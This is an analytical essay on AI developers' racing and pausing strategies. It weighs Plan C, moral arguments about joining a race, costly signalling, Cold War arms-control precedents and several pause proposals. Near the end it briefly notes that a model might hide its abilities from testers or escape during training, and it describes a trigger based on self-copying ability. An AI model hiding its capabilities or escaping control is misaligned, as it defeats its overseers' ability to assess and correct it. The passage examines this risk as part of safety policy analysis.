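Another argument for staying in the race is that researchers can learn the most about controlling advanced AI by working with it. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes Anthropic's strategy as staying at the frontier, which also gives it a say in policy, and racing to build AI of roughly human ability that can help with alignment research. Alexander gives the same reason for pausing only at the last moment, when the companies would have models on the brink of superintelligence to study and to use as researchers.

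Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that automated alignment research could help a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues for restraint because safety progress takes time, whoever does the work, and people need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might not have that time without a major slowdown, and Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

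He therefore wants society to "build the brakes", meaning gain the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that it must. But he is mostly discussing restraint by governments and groups of countries, and he lists several ways it could go wrong. It could concentrate power, give up ground to authoritarian regimes, cause a political backlash, or create an "overhang", in which unused progress builds up and capabilities jump when the restraint ends. Algorithms are also harder to monitor than computing power, and as they improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions can do more.

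For a single developer, the difficulty is that the fastest racer decides how much time everyone has. Whether standing aside adds time depends on copying, and whether the added time is worth more than access to frontier models depends on how much better that research is. Here is an illustration:

- If the careful developer stands aside, its rival reaches dangerous AI in 24 months. Researchers get 24 months of work on ordinary models.
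- If the careful developer races with a six-month lead, its rival copies its advances and gets there in 18 months. The careful developer is there by month 12 and spends the last six months studying its best model. Researchers get 12 ordinary months and six on a model at the brink.

Racing gives researchers more useful time only if a month with the brink model is worth more than two ordinary months. If the lead is one month, they get 17 ordinary months and one month with the brink model, which must be worth more than seven ordinary months. If the rival doesn't copy at all and would take 24 months either way, a month with the brink model only has to be worth more than one ordinary month.

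The comparison favours standing aside in one important respect, because it assumes that the rival would use other people's safety research. A developer that wins can apply its own methods to its own system, but one that has left the race must persuade the winner to adopt them, and a company in a hurry may ignore any that would slow it down. But the comparison also leaves out that a company that stops developing more capable models can move many more people and computers into alignment research.

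### Is there a lead to spend?

In CA23's view, Anthropic is following something like a one-company version of Plan C. CA23 describes the company's "revealed strategy" (what its actions suggest) as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. After that, Anthropic would finish the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else. Amodei describes his company differently, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

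CA23 offers several points in the strategy's defence. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few other plans for it are fully worked out. Commercial success also gives a company influence over policy. And if the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available. If both risks are close to zero, all that matters is who wins, so the p1 and p2 condition gives the same answer.

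CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month. Alexander's examples have longer leads, with one careful company six months ahead or two sharing a two-month lead. A month is enough if alignment needs only a few days of extra work, and six months is little better than one if it needs many years. Racing for a longer lead reduces the risk only if the work fits into the longer lead but not the shorter one. If the chance of that is 10%, a six-month lead is at most 10 percentage points more likely to prevent a catastrophe than a one-month lead, and any danger added by racing reduces that benefit.

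Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the project thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. On this view, Plan C might still be better than racing without stopping, but it would leave a large risk.

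Plan C also requires the companies to know when the last moment has come, which means estimating the progress of rivals that keep some of their models secret. Releasing their AI too early would waste part of the lead, and waiting too long would lose them the race. With a one-month lead, an error of a few weeks could do either. Two careful companies would also have to agree on when to stop and trust each other to do it, while each was tempted to finish first. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail.

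Even a company with a large lead may not want to use it to slow down. In the worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose rival never slows does better by continuing to race unless the hazard is above 15% a year. A company that had promised to use its lead this way would have to believe the danger was substantial just when its technology was most valuable, or accept a financial loss.

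Decker thinks it is too soon for a leading company to give up its lead by pausing. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within at least the next three years, partly because AI would still need people to keep the physical economy running. He expects a pause on today's models to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. Even if he is right about the danger, a company can't simply save its lead for later. Its rivals keep learning from its products and published research, so it has to keep racing to stay ahead, and they move faster as a result.

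Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C means accelerating in practice, because its first step is to race today and widen the lead, and the safety benefit comes only at the end. The practical worry is that the companies might carry out the first step and never reach the second, which would speed up the race with no extra safety research to make up for it. Buterin also objects to the plan on moral grounds.

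### Going no faster than the rival requires

A developer can slow down without leaving the race. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China down by other means.

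Like Plan C, this approach uses the lead for safety, but developers don't first try to extend it. They use it up gradually, which puts less pressure on the rival and gives the rival less to copy. However, they have less opportunity to study very advanced models during a final pause, and they need a good estimate of the rival's speed throughout.

Some forms of restraint delay AI progress only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, while its other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic instead kept each new model out of AI research for 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waiting 60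 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians from a forecasting model, and their uncertainty ranges are wide.

A company with a lead of several months could accept the shorter delays without losing its lead, even against a rival that never slows. The longer delays could use up most of a small lead, so a company that adopted them on its own would need to be fairly sure that its rival wasn't about to overtake it, or that losing to that rival wouldn't be much worse than winning.

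## Whether joining the race is wrong even if others would race anyway

So far, the case for standing aside has depended on how much risk a developer would add by joining. Some people think a developer should stop whatever that number is, because some acts are wrong even when someone else is about to do them. This is a form of *deontology*, the view that certain moral rules hold even when breaking them would have better results. The opposing view, *consequentialism*, judges acts only by their results. Applied to AI, the deontological argument is:

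1. A company that builds superintelligence imposes a grave risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
2. Imposing such a risk is wrong even if a rival would impose it anyway.
3. So the company must stop.

Mowshowitz defends a version of this view in his reply to Alexander, where he uses a heading to call building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil". But he says he isn't a deontologist, and he is unsure of the facts. He thinks alignment might be nearly hopeless in a race, or difficult but very doable, and that superintelligence might be a disaster even if alignment works. He also allows that a good enough reason could justify continuing, so he is defending a strong presumption against building it, not an absolute ban.

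### The risk and the people exposed to it

Amodei and Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the risk at 10% or more, so they would have trouble denying that it is grave. The claim about consent is less simple. Few people object when drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, because the risk is tiny, nearly everyone gains from roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. A 10% chance of killing everyone is a far larger risk. People would share in the benefits of a safe superintelligence, and someone with an incurable disease might gladly accept the gamble, but a developer can't exempt those who would refuse it.

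No company could get the consent of eight billion people, and a rule requiring it would forbid almost any technology with global side effects. A more workable rule would require permission from governments that answer to the people at risk. A law authorising the work would then weaken the objection, though one country's legislature can't consent for the rest of the world.

It is also hard to say what counts as imposing a risk that already exists. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. An equally risky developer then joins, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is still 20%, but the chance that the newcomer's own AI causes the catastrophe has risen from zero to 10%. A consequentialist sees no harm in joining, since the total hasn't changed. A deontologist objects to the 10% that the newcomer now imposes, and doesn't accept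 that the fall in the rival's share cancels it.

The developer's beliefs may also matter. The LessWrong post *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* argues that supporting an AI company breaks a moral rule only if the supporter thinks the company has a reasonable chance of causing extreme harm, and that critics of a supporter who doesn't think so should argue about the facts instead. This seems fair to individuals, but the rule would take worried developers out of the race and leave the unworried ones in it. One commenter replied that a rule should cover people with different beliefs, including those who think it gives the wrong answer in their case. We might also expect anyone building such a system to investigate the danger before feeling sure there is none.

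### George, Jim and the weight of one's own acts

The philosopher Bernard Williams famously defended the idea that it matters who does the deed. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal.

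If only results count, George should take the job. Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls *negative responsibility*. He thinks this gives the wrong answer for George. Williams argues that a person can build his life around a commitment, and that it is absurd and "an attack on his integrity" to demand that he drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results.

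Williams is less firm about Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain will free the rest if Jim shoots one of them himself, but if Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot, although he denies that this is obvious. So he doesn't support a rule that holds whatever the consequences.

A company that joins the race to keep a worse developer from winning claims to be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while the company has to guess what its rivals would do. The captives are begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people the company endangers have never asked it to take part. The company also chose to enter the race, and Jim walked into the square by accident. Its position is often closer to that of George, whose colleague can promise only that the weapons programme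 will move somewhat more slowly if he takes the job. Williams adds that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Likewise, a rival that keeps racing after a careful company withdraws is responsible for its own decision.

Someone who rejects an absolute ban can still give extra weight to a catastrophe of their own making. Let a catastrophe caused by one's own AI count as *m* times as bad as one caused by a rival's. In the previous section's example of two evenly matched developers, where competition raises the risk from the rival's AI from 20% to 30%, a developer that only wants to avoid a catastrophe may then join if m times half its own risk, plus 15%, is less than 20%. Its own risk must therefore be below 10%/m:

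| Weight on a catastrophe of one's own making (m) | Joining is acceptable if one's own risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

Anyone who thinks Jim should shoot must put m below 20, because Jim would be killing one person to stop Pedro from killing twenty. Even if m were 5, a company would have to be confident that its own superintelligence had less than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Williams would reject the calculation, because he objects to treating integrity as one more quantity to add up.

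### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover (2003) takes the consequentialist side in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He admits that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway covers not only a weapons scientist but also a hired killer or a gas chamber overseer, and that few people would take it seriously from the last two. But he doesn't think absolute bans are a good answer, because the list of forbidden acts would be very long and he has seen no consistent system for deciding what belongs on it.

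Glover also considers a principle he takes from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He argues that when following this principle leads to a worse result, the person avoids taking part in the wrong, but others are likely to suffer as a result.

Glover's own answer to the excuse is to count more of the consequences of each choice. A scientist who turns down weapons work is free to do something useful, may lower the standing of such research among colleagues, and can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. One who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Some effects, which Glover calls *spirals*, also feed on themselves, as a run on a currency does. One company's exit might start a spiral, though nobody can say in advance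 how many exits it would take. Glover accepts that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

The excuse also depends on a prediction that may be false. Governments often use the same excuse to defend arms exports. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) calls this the "inconsequence argument", because on this view a sale leaves a regime's victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been. The paper argues that such sales often do leave them worse off. Researchers at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, also found flaws in the US government's version of the argument and concluded that it overstates the risks of refusing to sell.

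### If every group that trusts itself races

Vitalik Buterin asks what would happen if every group that believes it is the good one acted on that belief. He starts from the Golden Rule and the philosopher Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which he sums up as treating others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C does the opposite, because the companies that trust themselves try to get ahead of everyone they trust less. He writes that Plan C and the plan in a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur "amount to basically the exact same thing", despite their difference in tone.

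Buterin takes part of his argument from Alexander's 2010s essay on symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for whoever uses it, while an asymmetric one, such as honest debate, favours the side that is right. A lead in computing power is symmetric, because it would help a reckless company win as surely as a careful one. Buterin also suggests that in an average conflict, both sides may have equally good reasons to think they are right. He has only medium confidence in his argument.

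This argument tests a rule by imagining that everyone follows it. Unlike the argument from superrationality, it doesn't rely on predicting that rivals will copy a developer that holds back. The number of developers who follow the rule can matter a lot. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two developers to five can raise the risk of catastrophe from zero to 60%. If three more companies join because each believes it is the careful one, the result could be very bad even if all of them are sincere.

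Glover has two objections to judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The first, which comes from the philosopher David Lyons, is that the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if every company raced. But if we describe the act as racing when withdrawal would change nothing, we are back to asking about the results of a single act. The second objection is that following the test can be disastrous if the description leaves out what others do. A country might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and be destroyed because no other country disarmed.

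These objections weaken the claim that a company must stop whatever its rivals do, but they don't remove the problem of self-trust. "Race if you are the most careful developer" might be a good rule, but a company can follow only "race if you think you are the most careful developer", and several companies can think that at once. Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, gives a similar reason for never assassinating elected leaders, which is that many more people think they can foresee a good result than can.

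Alexander's rule in that essay is to avoid anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that you would be cooperating while an enemy defects. The exception lets Ukraine keep its army. He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, since they have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so he doesn't see supporting one as a violation. But he notices that this reasoning would also excuse taking a job as a concentration camp guard to be 90% as brutal as the average guard, and he doesn't find a way out. A stricter reading of his rule might help, if it required a person to show both that the norm is broken and that an enemy would gain from their restraint. A company in a race could try to show the second, but a volunteer guard couldn't.

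EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin also expects Plan C to create mistrust among the safety-focused companies. He would prefer wider defences, split model weights and broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is unclear whether his approach would be safer, since reckless users could download the models too.

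### Elections, wars and doomsday devices

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander argues that if attempts at a mutual pause fail, the next step isn't to press the better side to surrender. He gives four analogies, which he admits are imperfect, and Pace answers with four of his own. The two sets roughly match by subject.

Whether it is wrong to join a race that others would run anyway depends on whether it's possible for neither side to win and whether taking part makes things worse. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. An election will have a winner whether or not any one person votes, and voting for a candidate doesn't make the other one more dangerous. Pace imagines working for an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the company's own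 staff are more upstanding. In that case, the world could do without either device, and building a second one adds to the danger.

Alexander wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, nor would he ask its soldiers to desert or its arms suppliers to stop. In Pace's analogy, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens arm to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The cases differ in who gets hurt. Ukraine uses force against an invader, while the citizens' militia would seize power from people who had done it no wrong. An AI company also endangers bystanders, including the citizens of countries with no part in the race. However, Pace asks what the government should do about the militia after the militia has stopped the cartels. By then it has lost its excuse, whereas nobody has stopped the AI companies' rivals.

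The nuclear analogies have the same gap. Pace answers Alexander's example of one-sided disarmament with a hypothetical world in which firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction. Badistan builds an arsenal to blackmail Goodistan, and Thirdistan rushes to do so first. Goodistan disrupts Badistan's plan and must decide whether to reward or punish Thirdistan. The important difference is that a nuclear arsenal can protect its owner by deterring an attack while it stays in its silos, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it is running.

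Even nuclear deterrence is morally disputed. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the common objection that it requires a country to intend, under certain conditions, to use its weapons immorally. He rejects that objection but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

Alexander also stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it. One more honest user probably does the site no harm, but the builders of Pace's second addictive social network would be killing their own users while they waited to improve it. In this respect, building frontier AI is more like Pace's cases than Alexander's, if the company heads' own estimates of the danger are right.

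### A company and an employee

A company decides whether the dangerous system gets built, so the moral argument applies to it directly. It can obey the rule without closing down. In the kind of pause Irving defends, a company moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work. But someone who accepts the moral argument can't agree to Irving's condition that training resumes if nobody else pauses, because under that argument a rival's racing doesn't excuse joining the race.

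If the rule is only a strong presumption, a company could still defend itself as Jim might, by showing that its participation prevents a much greater harm. Few organisations can train frontier models, so its choice can change the outcome, and it can't easily claim that someone else would take its place. It would need better evidence than its own opinion that it is more careful than its rivals.

An engineer is much easier to replace and so has a better claim that leaving would change nothing. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem that arises when the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no individual's act seems to matter. Glover illustrates part of this problem with 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. At first, each bandit steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later, each takes one bean from every villager's bowl and claims to have harmed nobody. The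 villagers still go hungry, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is equivalent to stealing one lunch.

If 2,000 engineers together created a 10% risk of killing eight billion people, each engineer's equal share would be 400,000 expected deaths. This is a reply to an engineer who thinks one contribution is too small to count, but not to one who is sure that a replacement would do the same work. If so, refusing the job wouldn't lower the risk, just as villagers gain nothing when one bandit leaves their beans and another takes them.

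Employees' duties may also depend on their jobs and beliefs. An alignment researcher may reduce the danger, and a less able successor might reduce it less, so the argument applies more clearly to people who make models more capable. Most frontier engineers could also find other work more easily than George, so refusing is less of a sacrifice for them. An engineer who leaves publicly can also do more than withdraw their labour. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works".

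Judging that an employee should quit is different from condemning the employee. Glover warns against confusing the two, since we can admire people for acting on principles we reject. He would admire the character of a Jim who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but not of one who had read an article by Williams and decided to preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die. In the discussion of *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry*, one participant is similarly willing to call a researcher's work evil but slower to call the researcher evil, because condemning the person closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually.

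## One-sided slowing meant to be answered

A developer that expects its rivals to race may still change their plans by slowing down first. In the stag hunt at a 20% risk of catastrophe, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too (the threshold q*). Slowing down first can work by raising the rival's confidence that the developer will hold back above that threshold.

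### What makes a pause convincing

Suppose Developer 2 thinks there is a 30% chance that Developer 1 is *willing*, meaning it will hold back as long as Developer 2 does, and a 70% chance that it is a *racer*, which will build regardless. Since 30% is below the 44% threshold, Developer 2 builds. Now Developer 1 announces a pause, as any willing developer would. If 80% of racers would also have announced one, Developer 2 should raise its 30% estimate only to 35%, because 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.35. If only 25% of racers would have done so, the estimate rises to 63%, and Developer 2 should hold back.

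In economics, a *costly signal* is a move that pretenders don't find worth copying. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, with education as his example. An employer can learn about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find the course harder to finish.

We can use the W, L, C payoffs (with W = 1, L = −1 and C = 9) to estimate how much a developer would have to give up by pausing to signal that it is willing to cooperate. A racer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% gets −0.45 when both build and 0.50 if it tricks its rival into holding back, a gain of 0.95. A willing developer that puts the risk at 20% gets −1.80 when both build and 0 if it persuades its rival to hold back too, a gain of 1.80. A pause that gives up between 0.95 and 1.80 is therefore worthwhile only for the willing developer. Even the low end of that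 range is almost as much as winning the race is worth.

No company is likely to sacrifice so much to be believed. But the racer gains 0.95 only if it can fool its rival for the whole race. A developer can convince its rival with a smaller sacrifice if the rival would detect cheating sooner. For example, if the rival would notice early enough that the trick raised the racer's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, the gain would be 0.19, and any sacrifice larger than that would be enough.

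Outsiders also have trouble judging how much a developer gives up to send a signal. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. A third pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved from capabilities to safety, a change that is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much, although the essay announcing the delay also contained other announcements that could have moved the price.

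The audience in China is even harder to convince. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the American executives' September calls for a slowdown to a wish to keep their market dominance. It noted that the same companies were still speeding up their work on computing power and new models. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Amodei's own plan gives them some grounds for suspicion because it includes both safety talks with China and continued limits on exports to it. A Chinese official could read a pause on those terms as a way to protect a lead.

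At home, the problem is that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, according to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

### Giving others a reason to follow

A first move can also change what rivals stand to gain. Once one company has adopted a safety practice, recruits and customers can ask the others why they haven't. Amodei credits this pressure with spreading Anthropic's practices. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

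Governments may find it easier to require something a company has already done. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting outside evaluators, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic's example may not have caused the recommendation, however, and hosting evaluators slows a developer far less than a pause would.

Finally, a pause gives a company practical experience. The company has to decide which projects count as capability research, what its staff will do instead, and how an outsider could check that it has paused. Others can then copy its answers. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because it gives the company practice at this kind of pacing.

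### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a scheme for first moves during the Cold War, which he set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A state that follows it should:

- announce publicly that it intends to reduce tension, then announce each step in advance and carry it out on schedule
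- choose steps that the other side can check, and that leave the state able to defend itself if the other side doesn't respond
- invite a response without making the step depend on one
- keep taking small steps for a while even if no response comes
- take bigger steps if the other side responds, and if it takes advantage, do just enough to restore the balance

Two tit-for-tat players that are already defecting will keep copying each other's defections forever. Osgood's scheme solves this by having one of them cooperate several times in a row, which gives the other time to notice the change. Each step is small, so a player gains little by faking one, and the first mover loses little if the other doesn't reciprocate.

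The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory studies in 1978 and found evidence for most of Osgood's recommendations, though the way people play for small sums is a poor guide to how governments behave.

### Three first moves in arms control

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 20 June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's.

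Kennedy's halt was a signal that required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could still test underground. He also had reason to expect the Soviet Union to respond in kind, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had already agreed to new talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the same speech.

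The second move went much further. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian work. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

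Nixon's decision was one of the most complete acts of unilateral disarmament of the Cold War, but it failed to convince the people it most needed to convince. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two sides pulled back thousands of warheads without a treaty, although American officials later doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it had promised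 to.

The ability to check compliance explains part of the difference between these outcomes. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. However, the Soviet Union answered the American withdrawals of 1991 within days, even though there were no inspections then either. The better explanation for that response is that the Soviet government wanted the same result. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared that someone would lose or steal small warheads scattered across a disintegrating country. In terms of the payoff tables, Soviet leaders in 1991 preferred mutual restraint to being the only side with the weapons, while in the 1970s they preferred having biological weapons that the other side lacked.

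Being exploited also did the United States little harm, because it still had nuclear weapons and its planners had doubted that biological weapons had much military use. An AI developer can't count on being harmed so little, because it might have no means left to retaliate if a rival used the pause to take a decisive lead.

AI development combines features of these cases. A huge training run needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, which outsiders could learn to monitor. But a small team looking for a better algorithm is more like a biological laboratory, since the same people and computers could be doing harmless work. A rival is therefore more likely to believe that a developer has halted large training runs than that it has halted research on better algorithms.

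### Irving's limited pause

In November 2026, Geoffrey Irving proposed that a single frontier company pause first. The company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It would move the researchers to alignment and product work, so nobody would have to lose a job. If others didn't pause in response, the company would resume training.

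The company defines the pause itself. Irving thinks this makes a pause much easier to start, because the company can fit the definition to its existing teams and disturb its other work less. It would also say that it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and adapt it to their work. Starting with its own definition avoids a long negotiation over what counts as a pause before anybody has paused. It also makes the pause affordable, because the company can keep selling its current models. In the imagined dialogue of *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of pausing likewise distinguishes training new systems from running the ones people already use.

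A promise to pause if others do may be harder to get than a pause. It looks easier because it requires nothing unless others cooperate, and any company willing to stop alone should surely be willing to stop with others. But Irving objects that the promise depends on ambiguous evidence. The company's managers would have to decide whether a rival had really stopped, whether its reason for stopping mattered, and whether it would start again soon, whereas companies are used to starting and stopping their own projects.

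Irving's plan ends with a similar judgement, because the company must decide whether anyone has followed. While it argues about the evidence, it stays paused, whereas a company that has only made a promise keeps racing. Staying paused is an advantage if the danger is high, but a drawback if a rival is pulling ahead.

The threat to resume should also make others more willing to join. Even a rival that puts the risk of catastrophe at only 5% does better by joining a lasting pause than by openly refusing, unless the pause would raise its chance of winning the race that follows above 74%, the threshold worked out for the repeated game. But it does better still by pretending to join and building in secret, which could be worth 0.50 to it instead of 0. The exit rule addresses only open refusal, so inspectors would have to catch secret cheating.

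A passage in the forum discussion *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* calls a unilateral halt "not credible without assurances" and predicts that it would favour the least responsible developers. Decker also expects trailing companies to catch up. Both objections are stronger against a long pause than a short one. Credibility is a particular problem for Irving's plan, because a company that decides for itself what to pause can exempt the work it most wants to continue. Moving staff to products also makes the pause a weaker signal, because the company benefits from the move.

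Restarting might be difficult too. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a pause would last an extremely long time, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. Both are discussing a general halt. If one company paused for a few weeks, investors could move their money to its rivals, so the company would need to worry more about its own funding than the field's.

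### Pause, negotiate, resume slowly

In the AI Futures Project's sequence, a country moves first. The United States would pause and negotiate, and would let its developers resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The pause would gain time and also show China that the United States was serious.

A national pause is a stronger signal than a company's because the whole American industry gives up progress, and it can't be a trick by one company to gain on another. It also prevents the pausing company's domestic rivals from taking its place. But the US government has to act first, and it has shown little wish to. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

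The plan's exit condition is harder to apply than Irving's. Under Irving's, a company can see fairly soon that no other company has announced a pause. But negotiators often hold out for better terms, so a Chinese refusal in the first month wouldn't prove that China was determined to race. If Chinese leaders knew that American developers would resume only when talks had failed, they could keep talking while their own companies caught up. A public deadline would limit this stalling, but it might also end talks that were close to success.

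Salib would add pressure by having the United States prepare to throttle China's progress if China refuses a mutual deal. Under Osgood's scheme, a country invites its rival to reciprocate and retaliates only if the rival takes advantage. A threat made at the start could make refusal worse for China, but it could also confirm the view in Global Times that the slowdown is a weapon against China.

### Pauses triggered by evidence of danger

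A developer can also promise to stop when its models reach a certain level of danger. For example, it might pause once a model could do 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself onto other computers and survive there, and resume only after showing that it could control such a model. Anthropic proposed something similar for the industry in June 2026, when it wanted developers to set up a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the risks (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

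Supporters argue that a later pause would be more useful because researchers could study more capable models and get help from them. They also expect the evidence to make people more willing to stop, and point out that the promise doesn't require anyone to give up current work. Some of them fear that an early pause would use up a lead and political goodwill that developers will need later. Others reply that an early pause would make later ones easier because it would create the tools and a precedent.

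A developer that pauses without explanation shows rivals only what it is willing to do. If it also publishes the test result that caused the pause, rivals may raise their own estimates of the risk. In the example where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a rival whose estimate rises from 5% to 20% moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Rivals also have more reason to believe the result if the developer gave up revenue because of it.

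The test is the weak point, because a model might hide its abilities from the testers or escape during training, before anyone has tested it. A company under pressure can also argue that the result is unclear, or choose a trigger it doesn't expect to reach. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but a rival can't observe a change in belief. The AI Futures Project thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. For now it prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

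A trigger also tends to stop the leader first, because the leader is the first to build a model dangerous enough to set it off. If its competitors haven't adopted the same trigger, they can overtake the leader while it is stopped.

### Checks, deadlines and answers

*Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* argues that a global pause would have to meet four conditions, including verifiable compliance, and that none of them holds. A developer that slows down on its own needs less verification at the start, because it doesn't wait for proof that others are slowing too, but it needs verification later to decide whether to continue.

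| Plan | What others must be able to check | How long to wait | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osgood's scheme | Each announced step | Several small steps, even without a reply | A step of similar value, perhaps of a different kind |
| Irving's limited pause | That large training runs have stopped, and ideally what the researchers are now doing | Less time than the company's lead | Another frontier developer stops its own runs |
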